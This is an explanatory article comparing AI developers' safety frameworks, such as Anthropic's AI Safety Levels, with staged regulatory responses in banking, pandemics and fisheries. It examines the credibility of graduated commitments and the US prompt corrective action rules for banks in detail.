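# AI safety levels compared with staged responses in banking, pandemics and fisheries

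## What are AI safety levels, and what are they being compared with?

AI safety levels are a way of deciding in advance how much protection an AI model needs. An AI company describes the dangerous things a model might be able to do, tests new models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model can do them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first scheme of this kind in September 2023 and called its grades AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar schemes within a year, under other names. Governments had long used similar staged responses, including rules for banks that are weakening, alert levels for pandemics and catch limits for shrinking fish stocks.

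### Frontier models and the rules developers write for them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can now also browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long tasks on a computer. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, expect these few systems to have the most hazardous and least predictable capabilities. The unpredictability is a large part of the problem. Abilities such as planning a cyberattack emerge from general training without anyone programming them in, and developers often discover them only after release.

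Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as an attempt to deal with risks that do not exist when the policy is written but could emerge quickly. The company also hoped that a published rule making safeguards a condition of launching a model would get its own staff to build them on time, and that competitors and lawmakers would copy the idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more general reason in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says the size of the risk depends partly on how developers test their safeguards and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

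Other companies did copy the approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview from METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations. The frameworks vary a good deal. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are descriptions of what a model can do that trigger stronger safeguards, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Publishing a framework is no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

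### If-then commitments

Most of the rules in these frameworks are conditional, and Bengio and colleagues named them "if-then" commitments. They urged companies to publish the specific safety measures they will take if they find specific red-line capabilities in their systems. They meant this as a stopgap until governments finished writing regulation. Karnofsky (2024) credits the term to earlier work and explains the idea at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to do so.

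Karnofsky has a stake in the subject. He discloses in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president, and he worked with METR on early versions of the idea in 2023. He led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His rough figures are a person with a college education but no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined user who wanted such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly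 unlikely to get hold of its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Theft matters because anyone with the weights can run the model and undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Until a developer can meet both conditions, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Karnofsky takes this to mean a likely pause in development once warning signs appear.

Finding out whether the "if" has come true is hard. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Developers instead rely mostly on easier tests, such as questions about biology. A poor score is decent evidence that the model could not replace an expert adviser, but a good score is inconclusive. Some developers therefore build in a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is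 near.

The appeal is partly political, because people who expect dangerous capabilities next year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them. The second group can sign because it expects to pay for little beyond the tests. Karnofsky acknowledges that the approach suits risks that arrive as a few distinct catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents, and he does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

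### The levels at three developers

Anthropic (2023) originally defined AI safety levels (ASLs) by pairing each class of model with a set of safeguards. ASL-1 covered systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program; ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day; and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomy. Since October 2024, "ASL" has referred only to the safeguards, and separate capability thresholds have determined when they are required. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still uses the label for protections already in place, but no longer uses it to plan for future models.

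Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment (roughly, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend). In April 2026 the company added a lower set, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe.

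OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

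### Where the name comes from

Anthropic modeled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels (BSLs), the four standards for laboratory work with dangerous microbes. Each biosafety level is essentially a list of precautions, which the government's manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, divides into practices, safety equipment and features of the building.

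The requirements for BSL-3, the level for agents such as the tuberculosis bacterium, are specific enough that an inspector who knew nothing about tuberculosis could check most of them in an afternoon. The laboratory must restrict entry, train its staff to handle the agent, and decontaminate its waste. Staff handle infectious material inside a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps airborne particles away from the worker, and they wear protective clothing and, depending on the risk, respirators. The building needs two self-closing doors in a row at the entrance, a hands-free sink near the exit, and ventilation that draws air from clean areas toward contaminated ones.

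Anthropic kept the biosafety principle that each level adds to the measures of the one below. It also pointed out that the analogy does not fully hold, because the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist today, while ASLs above the current one deal with systems that nobody has built. The company compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

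A laboratory can settle its biosafety level before work starts, because a given microbe will be about as dangerous next year as it is now. But AI models grow more capable with each generation, so a developer has to notice the change and respond in time. In this respect, a developer is more like a bank supervisor or a fishery manager, who also has to monitor something that keeps changing.

### Banks, pandemics and fisheries

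Prompt corrective action (PCA) is the US rule that ties mandatory restrictions on a bank to falling levels of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Pandemic alert levels are numbered stages, each with restrictions on activities such as gatherings, business and travel. Several governments used them against Covid-19. A harvest control rule is a pre-agreed formula that sets fishing pressure or catch from the estimated size of a fish stock.

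### Terms and questions

A mobile phone contract illustrates most of the remaining vocabulary. Suppose the provider slows a customer's connection to one megabit per second after 20 gigabytes of use in a month. Reaching 20 gigabytes is the trigger, a condition set in advance that calls for a response. The trigger and the response together make one step, so a contract with further slowdowns at 30 and 40 gigabytes has three steps. If the connection instead slowed gradually as use rose past 20 gigabytes, the contract would have a ramp. If the provider cut the customer off instead of slowing the connection, that would be an all-or-nothing response, which has no intermediate form.

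The last step in a staged response is often all-or-nothing, such as closing a bank, closing a fishery or halting AI development. Pausing the general release of new advanced models is a narrower measure than halting development. Anthropic had such a pause in place by November 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

A response is specified if someone wrote it down before the trigger, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether it happened. "One megabit per second" is specified, but "appropriate traffic management" is too vague to check. A response is affordable if the body that must carry it out can bear the cost without having a strong reason to evade or rewrite the rule. Slowing down heavy users costs a phone company little, but cutting them all off might lose it so many customers that it would raise the limit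 instead.

Four questions can be put to every one of these systems.

1. Does a written response exist before the trigger? A developer can name a trigger and leave the response open. Karnofsky found this in Google DeepMind's first framework, under which the company chose mitigations case by case. There are also intermediate forms. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that risk is low, and gives only a general idea of the controls they would probably need. This is close to a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

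2. What does the response cost, and who pays? A minister who orders shops to close does not lose the day's takings, whereas a developer that holds back a model gives up its own revenue. Costs can also climb steeply from one level to the next. The research institute RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5, by the strength of attacker it should withstand. Anthropic reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but it cites RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible".

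3. Does the response grow in proportion to the danger? Anthropic states on its policy page that the governance of AI risk should be "proportional". With a ramp, this depends on the slope. With steps, it depends on how many there are and how far apart they lie: a ladder that demands almost nothing until its top rung is graduated only on paper.

4. Is the response automatic, or a matter of judgment? Judgment can enter at two points, when someone decides whether the trigger has been met and when someone decides what to do about it. Bengio and colleagues wanted policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones. Anthropic found its own thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected, and in some cases could tell that a model had come close to one without being sure that it had passed it. Bank capital and fish stocks at least come as numbers, although accountants and biologists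 have to estimate those numbers and sometimes get them wrong.

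## Why might small, specified steps be carried out when drastic ones are not?

A drastic response can be well worth threatening because the threat may change how people behave beforehand. Once the trigger is met, it is too late for that, and whoever made the threat mostly sees the downsides of acting on it, so the response may no longer be worth carrying out. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it is the main theoretical reason to expect modest promises to be kept more often than severe ones.

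### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the problem its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, but if people did, it would rather pay for dams and levees than let the houses flood. If it announced that it would never build flood defenses and people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But people can predict what the government will want to do once the houses exist, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

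Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and that policymakers will choose in the same way later. Suppose there are two periods. People decide what to do in the first partly by predicting policy in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose treats that behavior as settled, and so ignores how expectations of the policy shaped it. The consistent policy is therefore usually worse than one fixed in advance, even when nobody is foolish or short-sighted.

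In the flood plain, the remedy is a law against building. This law is absolute but easy to enforce while the land is still empty, so a severe rule can be practical if it applies early enough. Kydland and Prescott also wanted rules to be slow to change, and simple enough that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them. They suggested that Congress could legislate tax and monetary rules that take effect only after two years.

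### Closing a bank

*A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) applies the problem to bank supervision, where the drastic threat is closure. A supervisor wants banks to believe that it will close any bank that exhausts its capital, because that belief discourages reckless lending. But closing a bank cannot undo the bad loans it has already made, so the supervisor has to weigh the immediate and visible cost of closure against the chance that the bank recovers. A bank that expects leniency has less reason to raise new capital on its own.

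The temptation grows when many banks are in trouble at once. In a Bank of England working paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer show that if only a few banks fail, healthy banks can buy them, but if many fail, the regulator does best to rescue some or all of them. Because banks can anticipate this, they have a reason to take the same risks as each other, which makes a mass failure more likely.

Leniency can be the right policy, and regulators can also be tempted to be too strict. Kocherlakota and Shim (2005), in *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, built a model in which the best regulation can include forbearance, meaning that the regulator leaves a problem bank open. Kasa and Spiegel (2008), in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, describe a regulator that has promised to judge banks against the industry average, which means being lenient in bad years, but is later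 tempted to close the unlucky banks before they gamble on a recovery. Kasa and Spiegel see two restraints on breaking such promises. The regulator wants to be believed when it deals with the same banks again, and a law can partly bind it even if that law allows generous exceptions.

A milder rule can also make a credible drastic threat unnecessary. Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, find that limits on how much firms may borrow relative to their value can remove the government's incentive to bail them out. With such limits in place, the government no longer has to convince anyone that it will let firms fail.

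### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, came to a similar view by studying how inspectors deal with firms. They observe that a regulatory agency's only effective power is often to suspend or withdraw a license. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that an agency can do it only after the most extraordinary offenses, and the station knows this. A very strict law can thus produce less enforcement than a milder one. They also note that many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers if the penalty is mandatory imprisonment.

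Their alternative is the enforcement pyramid, a series of increasingly severe sanctions that the regulator climbs only as far as the firm's resistance requires. In their example, it starts with persuasion and moves to a warning letter, fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the license and finally permanent revocation. A firm that ignores the letter has good reason to expect a fine, because the regulator can impose one without an outcry. Rising penalties also discourage stalling. Without them, firms gain by haggling over a rule instead of complying, since haggling postpones the expense and may win concessions.

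The severe sanction stays in the system, and Ayres and Braithwaite think its availability is why persuasion works at the base and most cases never reach the top. They cite a study of 96 Australian agencies that identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. One was a central bank that could take over commercial banks. This fits the theory, but the record would look the same if the agencies had not dared to use their powers. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects the claim as a general theory of how to influence behavior. It cites findings that nonviolent resistance to a regime succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and that a violent fringe makes a nonviolent movement less effective.

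Unlike the pyramid, which is a response to defiance, the steps for banks, epidemics and fish stocks are responses to a worsening condition. Ayres and Braithwaite say their own example ladder would not suit banking. Their reasoning about credibility applies more widely, because it depends on what the body in charge is willing to do.

### An illustrative example

A simple inequality captures much of this. Suppose that a body carries out a response only if

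C ≤ pL + R

C is what the response costs the body, p is the probability of a disaster if the body does nothing, and L is the loss from that disaster as the body counts it. R is the penalty for breaking its promise, such as a fine or a loss of trust. If the response works, it averts an expected loss of pL.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 300 and R is 20, in any unit of money, and that p is 10 percent. The expected loss is then 30, so the body will pay up to 50 (30 plus R) to keep its promise. It will therefore carry out a step that costs 15, but not a halt that costs 100. The step is assumed to be enough to prevent the disaster at this level of danger.

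The body will pay more as p rises. The table is based on the assumption that stronger and more expensive measures become necessary as this happens.

| Probability of disaster (p) | Expected loss (pL) | Most the body will pay (pL + R) | Cost of the measure needed | Would the body accept a halt costing 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 35 | 5 | No |
| 10% | 30 | 50 | 15 | No |
| 20% | 60 | 80 | 40 | No |
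| 30% | 90 | 110 | 100 (the halt) | Yes |

The body acts once p reaches 5 percent if its rules include all four steps. If the halt is the only response available, it does nothing until p reaches about 27 percent, regardless of the trigger in its rules.

The penalty R depends on how clearly a response is specified, because outsiders can punish a broken promise only if they can tell that it was broken. When p is 10 percent and R is 20, the body will accept a cost of up to 50, so it carries out a measure that costs 40. If the promise is too vague for anyone to establish a breach, R falls to zero and the body will accept a cost of only 30, so it does not carry out the measure. A large enough penalty can also make a drastic promise credible. At 10 percent, the body would accept the halt if R were 70.

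The example is favorable to small steps in two ways. The step that costs 15 satisfies the inequality even if it does nothing to reduce the danger, because the penalty of 20 exceeds its cost. A body can therefore carry out every step on time without protecting anyone. The example also assumes that the body counts the whole loss. If four-fifths of the loss falls on other people and the body ignores that part, it will accept a cost of at most 32 when p is 20 percent, so it will stop following the ladder when it reaches the measure that costs 40.

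### Reporting just below the line

Steps also create an incentive to stay just short of the trigger. Economists have studied this mostly in taxation, where *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes kinks from notches. In an income tax, the marginal rate jumps at a kink, while the tax bill itself jumps at a notch (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022, *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*). A person who crosses a kink pays a higher rate on the next dollar, but earning one more dollar to cross a notch can raise the tax bill by far more than a dollar.

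In an American example from Slemrod's *Buenas notches* (2013), a married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim a tax credit of 50 percent on up to $2,000 of retirement savings. At $30,001 the credit fell to 20 percent, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600. Manufacturers also respond to such thresholds. The US tax on cars with poor fuel economy rises in steps, and Slemrod reports that models cluster just on the lower-tax side of the thresholds. Improving fuel economy by 0.1 miles per gallon saves about $800 in tax on average if it moves a car across a threshold, but a carmaker has little reason to improve a model that is far from one. In Indonesia, where motorcycles were taxed less than cars, firms began to sell a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers.

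In the illustrative ladder, a body that estimates p at 31 percent must halt, at a cost of 100. If it reports 29 percent, the required step costs only 40, so understating the estimate by two points saves it 60. If the only step were a halt at 30 percent, the same understatement would save it 100. If the cost instead rose evenly from zero to 100 as p went from zero to 30 percent, understating an estimate within that range by two points would save about 7. More steps make each jump in cost smaller, provided the costs are spread out.

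People do not always respond to notches. According to Slemrod, many wage earners in Pakistan stayed just above an income tax notch, where a slightly lower income would have left them better off. The self-employed responded more. In the American retirement credit, bunching was strongest among people with business income, who have more discretion over the figure they report. A body that measures its own trigger has similar discretion.

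### The case for a bright line

A bright line, meaning a single clear limit with a single response, has considerable advantages. It is easier to police because an outsider needs to check only one measurement and one action, which is why Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules. In the example, a clear line raises R, because the body cannot pass off a breach as a matter of interpretation. Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it. The enemy knows that the army will fight, because it cannot retreat. With a series of many steps, the body can always retreat by saying that the next measure will do instead.

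Fewer thresholds also mean fewer disputes. Slemrod compares exam marks out of 100, where every student has a reason to ask for another point, with letter grades, where only students near a boundary do, although they complain harder. Similarly, if a body that wants to delay can spend three months disputing whether it has met each trigger, four triggers give it a year of delay and one gives it three months. A ramp can be disputed at every point, although complexity alone need not rule one out. Since 2004, Germany has had a marginal income tax rate that rises continuously with income over certain ranges.

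These benefits depend on being able to tell when a threshold has been crossed. The US tax rules separate employees from independent contractors with a test of twenty factors, many of them difficult or impossible to measure, so the boundary is unclear even though the consequence is all-or-nothing. Poor measurement also undermines closely spaced steps. If a body can estimate p only to within five percentage points, it cannot reliably tell the 5 percent step from the 10 percent step, and it may do better with one limit set well below the level it fears.

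The most serious objection to responding in steps is that the danger may outgrow each measure before it takes effect. Ayres and Braithwaite quote the strategist Thomas Schelling on a similar limit to graduated deterrence, which he thought could work after an attack had begun "if the aggressive move takes time".

Suppose every measure in the illustrative ladder, including the halt, takes six months to work. In that time, p grows by a factor of about 1.4 if it doubles once a year, and fourfold if it doubles every three months.

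| Trigger | p when the measure takes effect, if p doubles every year | p when the measure takes effect, if p doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 20% |
| 10% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 28% | 80% |
| 30% | 42% | Disaster already certain |

If p doubles every year, each of the first three measures takes effect before p reaches the next trigger. If it doubles every three months, the danger is already at least one step beyond what each measure was designed for by the time that measure takes effect. The halt would then come too late to matter, and the body would fail even though it had carried out each step as written.

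Fast growth also raises the burden the body should be willing to accept. At the 10 percent trigger, a body that considers only the present danger will accept a burden of up to 50 and will refuse the halt. If it expects p to be 40 percent by the time a response takes effect, the expected loss is 120, and it should accept up to 140. The halt is then justified, even though it looks excessive on the day of the decision. With yearly doubling, the same calculation gives a limit of about 62, which is still too low to justify the halt.

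Earlier triggers can make up for some of the lost time. If the danger grows fourfold during the wait, the body can set each trigger at a quarter of the level the measure is meant to handle. The measure designed for 20 percent, which costs 40, would then be due at 5 percent. But at 5 percent, a body that judges by the present danger will pay no more than 35, so it would not carry out the measure.

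## How does the bank capital ladder work, and did its early steps prevent failures?

Congress created prompt corrective action (PCA) in response to a decade in which supervisors let failing lenders stay open. In the US, 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings and loan institutions, which specialized in home mortgages, closed or received financial assistance from 1980 through 1994. Dealing with them cost $197.6 billion, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), a joint report by the inspectors general of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

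Deposit insurance made it expensive to delay action against weak banks. Insured depositors have no reason to leave a weak bank, and owners who have already lost most of their stake have little reason to be careful, because they keep the profit if a risky loan pays off and the insurance fund covers the loss if it fails. Supervisors who practiced forbearance, hoping that a bank would grow out of its problems, gave it more time to make risky loans.

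In *Bank Supervision* (1991), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the cause of the problem. Supervisors could choose from many measures and preferred to work informally with banks. In testimony also titled *Bank Supervision*, GAO judged that supervisors should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the 72 cases.

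Forbearance had short-term benefits. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares states where regulators were more and less lenient during the savings and loan crisis. The lenient states had more lending and real estate activity at first, but larger declines in real estate, credit and output after forbearance ended in 1989. The paper estimates that stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990–1991. To separate the effect of leniency from that of local economic conditions, it uses the uneven spread of one type of bank charter in the 1800s, so the estimate depends on the assumption that this old pattern affected the later economy only through leniency.

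GAO proposed a system of "tripwires" that would require forceful action at set points. The first would have responded to unsafe practices before a bank's capital began to fall. Regulators objected that they could not quantify everything they examined, especially the quality of management, and that they needed discretion. Congress passed a law in December 1991. Section 38 (PCA) tied restrictions to capital, and Section 39 required regulators to set standards for other matters, such as lending practices, asset quality and earnings. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards on assets and earnings. Regulators issued broad guidelines instead, so the remaining mandatory steps all depended on capital.

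### Capital and the five categories

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes. A bank with $100 million in loans and other assets and $92 million in deposits and other debts has $8 million in capital, so it can lose that much before it owes more than it owns.

Regulators compare several kinds of capital with the size of the bank. Common equity tier 1 is the strictest kind, made up mostly of common stock and retained profits. Tier 1 adds some forms of preferred stock, and total capital also includes limited amounts of certain debts and reserves for bad loans. The three risk-based ratios divide these amounts by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. For example, a US government bond adds nothing to the total, while an ordinary business loan adds its full value. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by average total assets, without adjusting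 for risk.

These are the thresholds for national banks as of July 2026, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures and capital categories*.

| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Common equity tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
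| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must meet every ratio to qualify for the top two categories. Tangible equity is roughly tier 1 capital without assets such as goodwill, which would be worth little in a sale. The largest banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio, and qualifying small banks can choose a simpler test based on one leverage ratio.

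### What each step requires

Title 12 of the U.S. Code bars every bank from paying a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. The other measures get stricter as a bank falls to a lower capital category, and each category keeps the restrictions of the one above it.

| Category | Automatic | Left to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | No further restrictions | No PCA measures |
| Adequately capitalized | No new or renewed brokered deposits | The FDIC may grant a waiver |
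| Undercapitalized | No brokered deposits, dividends or management fees; a limit on growth; a capital restoration plan; prior approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business | Any measure from the next step |
| Significantly undercapitalized | No bonuses or raises for senior executives without approval | At least one of a list that includes a forced sale of shares, a merger, limits on deposit rates, a cut in assets and new management |
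| Critically undercapitalized | No payments on subordinated debt after 60 days; FDIC approval for unusual transactions | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, or another measure that the FDIC agrees is better |

Brokered deposits come through middlemen who move large sums to whichever bank pays well. They let a weak bank grow quickly, and the money can leave just as fast. A separate section of the law limits them, using the PCA categories.

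The automatic measures take effect without a decision by the regulator. Most of the others require an order, but the law limits the regulator's discretion not to issue one. The regulator must order a significantly undercapitalized bank to sell shares or merge, to cap its deposit rates, and to restrict its dealings with affiliated companies, unless the regulator determines that a given measure would not help. The same rules apply to an undercapitalized bank that fails to produce an acceptable plan or carry it out.

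Closure has the tightest deadlines. A receiver takes over a failed bank to sell it or wind it up, while a conservator runs it for a time. A regulator that wants to do something other than appoint one of them must document its reasons, obtain the FDIC's agreement and repeat the process every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, is following its plan, has sound or improving earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

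Most of these responses are specific enough for an outsider to check, though deciding whether a restoration plan rests on "realistic assumptions" takes more judgment. An inspector general must also review the supervision of any bank whose failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million.

### An invented bank on its way down

Suppose a bank has $750 million in business loans and $250 million in US government bonds. It owes $920 million, so it has $80 million in capital. All of it is common equity, so every capital ratio uses the same figure. The bank then writes off one group of bad loans after another.

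| Total loan losses | Capital left | Total risk-based ratio | Tangible equity as a share of assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 million | 10.7% | 8.0% | Well capitalized |
| $15 million | $65 million | 8.8% | 6.6% | Adequately capitalized |
| $28 million | $52 million | 7.2% | 5.3% | Undercapitalized |
| $42 million | $38 million | 5.4% | 4.0% | Significantly undercapitalized |
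| $62 million | $18 million | 2.6% | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalized |

After $15 million in losses, the bank needs a waiver to renew its brokered deposits. If it has $100 million of these deposits and must pay other savers half a percentage point more to replace them, the step costs it $500,000 a year. It could avoid this by raising $8.5 million from investors, which would make it well capitalized again.

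When losses reach $28 million, the bank has to cancel its dividend, which might have been $4 million a year. It also has to stop growing until the regulator accepts its restoration plan, generally due within 45 days. The plan must show how the bank will find at least $5.8 million in capital. If the bank has a parent company, the parent must guarantee the plan and can be liable for up to 5 percent of the bank's assets.

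At $42 million, the regulator will normally order the bank to merge or to sell enough shares to become adequately capitalized, which would take $18.6 million. If investors paid full book value for the new shares, they would own a third of the bank. They are unlikely to pay that much for a bank in trouble, so the existing owners would probably give up a larger share.

The 90-day deadline starts when losses reach $62 million, and a receivership would normally leave the owners with nothing. Yet the bank is less than $1 million short of the 2 percent line, so it could escape the category by raising $1 million or by delaying recognition of $1 million in losses.

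The costs to a bank's owners rise in stages long before the regulator closes the bank. The regulator can easily afford the early steps because the bank pays for nearly all of them.

### Did the threat make banks hold more capital?

Banks built up capital after the law passed. At the end of 1991, 388 commercial banks would have fallen into one of the three undercapitalized categories. When the thresholds took effect in December 1992, 142 banks did, and a year later the number was 48. Some of the 388 probably disappeared rather than recovered, since 180 banks failed in 1992.

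Aggarwal and Jacques (1998), in *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, tried to isolate the effect of the rule. They studied 2,552 banks with at least $100 million in assets and used 1991 as the baseline. Their model assumes that a bank closes part of the gap between its actual and target capital each year, and they tested whether weaker banks began to close it faster. They estimated capital and risk together because a bank that has to hold more capital might compensate by making riskier loans.

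Adequately capitalized banks adjusted faster in 1992 and 1993, in most cases at two to four times the 1991 rate. Undercapitalized banks also sped up, most clearly in 1992, when they still had time to escape the restrictions. Both groups shifted toward assets with lower risk weights, but the results for bad loans were mostly insignificant. Aggarwal and Jacques control for bank income, an important source of new capital, but they warn that other new capital rules arrived at about the same time, which makes it hard to attribute the change to PCA.

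Later evidence also points to an effect on banks that are still above the minimum. *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management* (Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues, 2017) examined FDIC-supervised banks from 1996 through 2014, using confidential and public records. Before the financial crisis, banks in the well capitalized category seemed to have strong incentives to reach their capital targets. During the crisis, many seemed even keener to stay in the top two categories. FDIC officials similarly told GAO, for *Bank Regulation* (2011), that banks often hold extra capital to avoid triggering the mandatory measures.

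### The record in the financial crisis

PCA had its first serious test after 2007. GAO counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three undercapitalized categories from January 2006 through September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period. Only 30 were still open, no longer undercapitalized and not on the problem list.

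All 270 failures caused losses to the fund, even though a main purpose of the law was to close banks while they could still cover their debts. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first entering PCA, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that went through PCA, but the difference was not statistically significant.

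That comparison is a weak test of the rule. The law also covered the 25 banks, but they failed before their reported capital had fallen far enough to trigger it. The comparison also includes only failed banks, so it leaves out any bank that PCA saved. It does show that the early steps did little for banks that later failed.

One reason is that the steps came too late and too close together. The inspectors general examined 108 failed banks that had entered the process and found that only 22 had passed through all three undercapitalized categories. Twenty had dropped straight from one of the top two categories to the bottom. In a group of 120 failures, the median bank failed 107 days after it became undercapitalized. The restoration plan alone can take 105 days, since the bank generally has 45 days to submit it and the regulator has 60 days to respond.

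Regulators did carry out the final step. They closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalized banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. This speed is striking because regulators who plan to close failing banks are tempted to delay when the time comes, a problem called time inconsistency. Under this rule, they could delay only with a written justification and another agency's consent. Officials told the inspectors general that the "bright line" was easy for bankers and state regulators to understand. State regulators often faced heavy pressure to be lenient, and federal officials told GAO that the rule helped them resist it.

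Closing a bank was also easier than it sounds. The FDIC usually sells a failed bank's business to another bank, and its officials said that the 90 days of notice gave buyers time to inspect the assets and led to higher bids. Most of the banks that failed after entering PCA were also small, with median assets of $263 million. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that a large bank short of capital was more likely to get financial help or extra time, and the government did rescue some large banks during the crisis.

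Failures remained expensive despite prompt closure. One quarter before they failed, banks in this crisis had median equity of 1.76 percent of assets, compared with minus 1.03 percent in 1980–1994. But the inspectors general estimated losses at about 25 percent of assets, up from about 21 percent in the earlier period. FDIC officials cautioned that these were early estimates. At 190 failed banks, independent appraisers valued the assets at a median of 36 percent below book value. At that discount, an immediate sale of the invented bank's remaining $938 million in assets would raise about $600 million, against debts of $920 million. A trigger at 2 percent leaves almost no protection against valuation errors of that size.

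### Capital as a late signal

Capital is a lagging measure because it falls only after borrowers stop paying, the bank or an examiner recognizes that the loans have lost value, and the bank deducts the loss. Nearly all of the 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010 had capital well above the top PCA threshold a year before failing.

Other indicators worsened earlier. At the end of 2007, nonperforming loans and repossessed property came to 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at healthy banks. GAO built a model that combined such indicators with capital. Using data from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20 percent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without ever triggering PCA, and about 3 percent for healthy banks.

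The capital figure also depends on the people who report and check it. Among FDIC-supervised banks that entered PCA, 22 percent had to amend their financial reports, and the amendments generally lowered reported capital. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) finds that closure decisions usually rest on reported equity, but that supervisors help determine that figure by making troubled banks recognize losses. During the financial crisis, stricter supervision led to lower reported equity, faster closure and lower costs for the FDIC, though it could also reduce lending. Forbearance is therefore still possible under an automatic rule, because a supervisor who enforces the deadline can still be lenient about when a bank recognizes loan losses.

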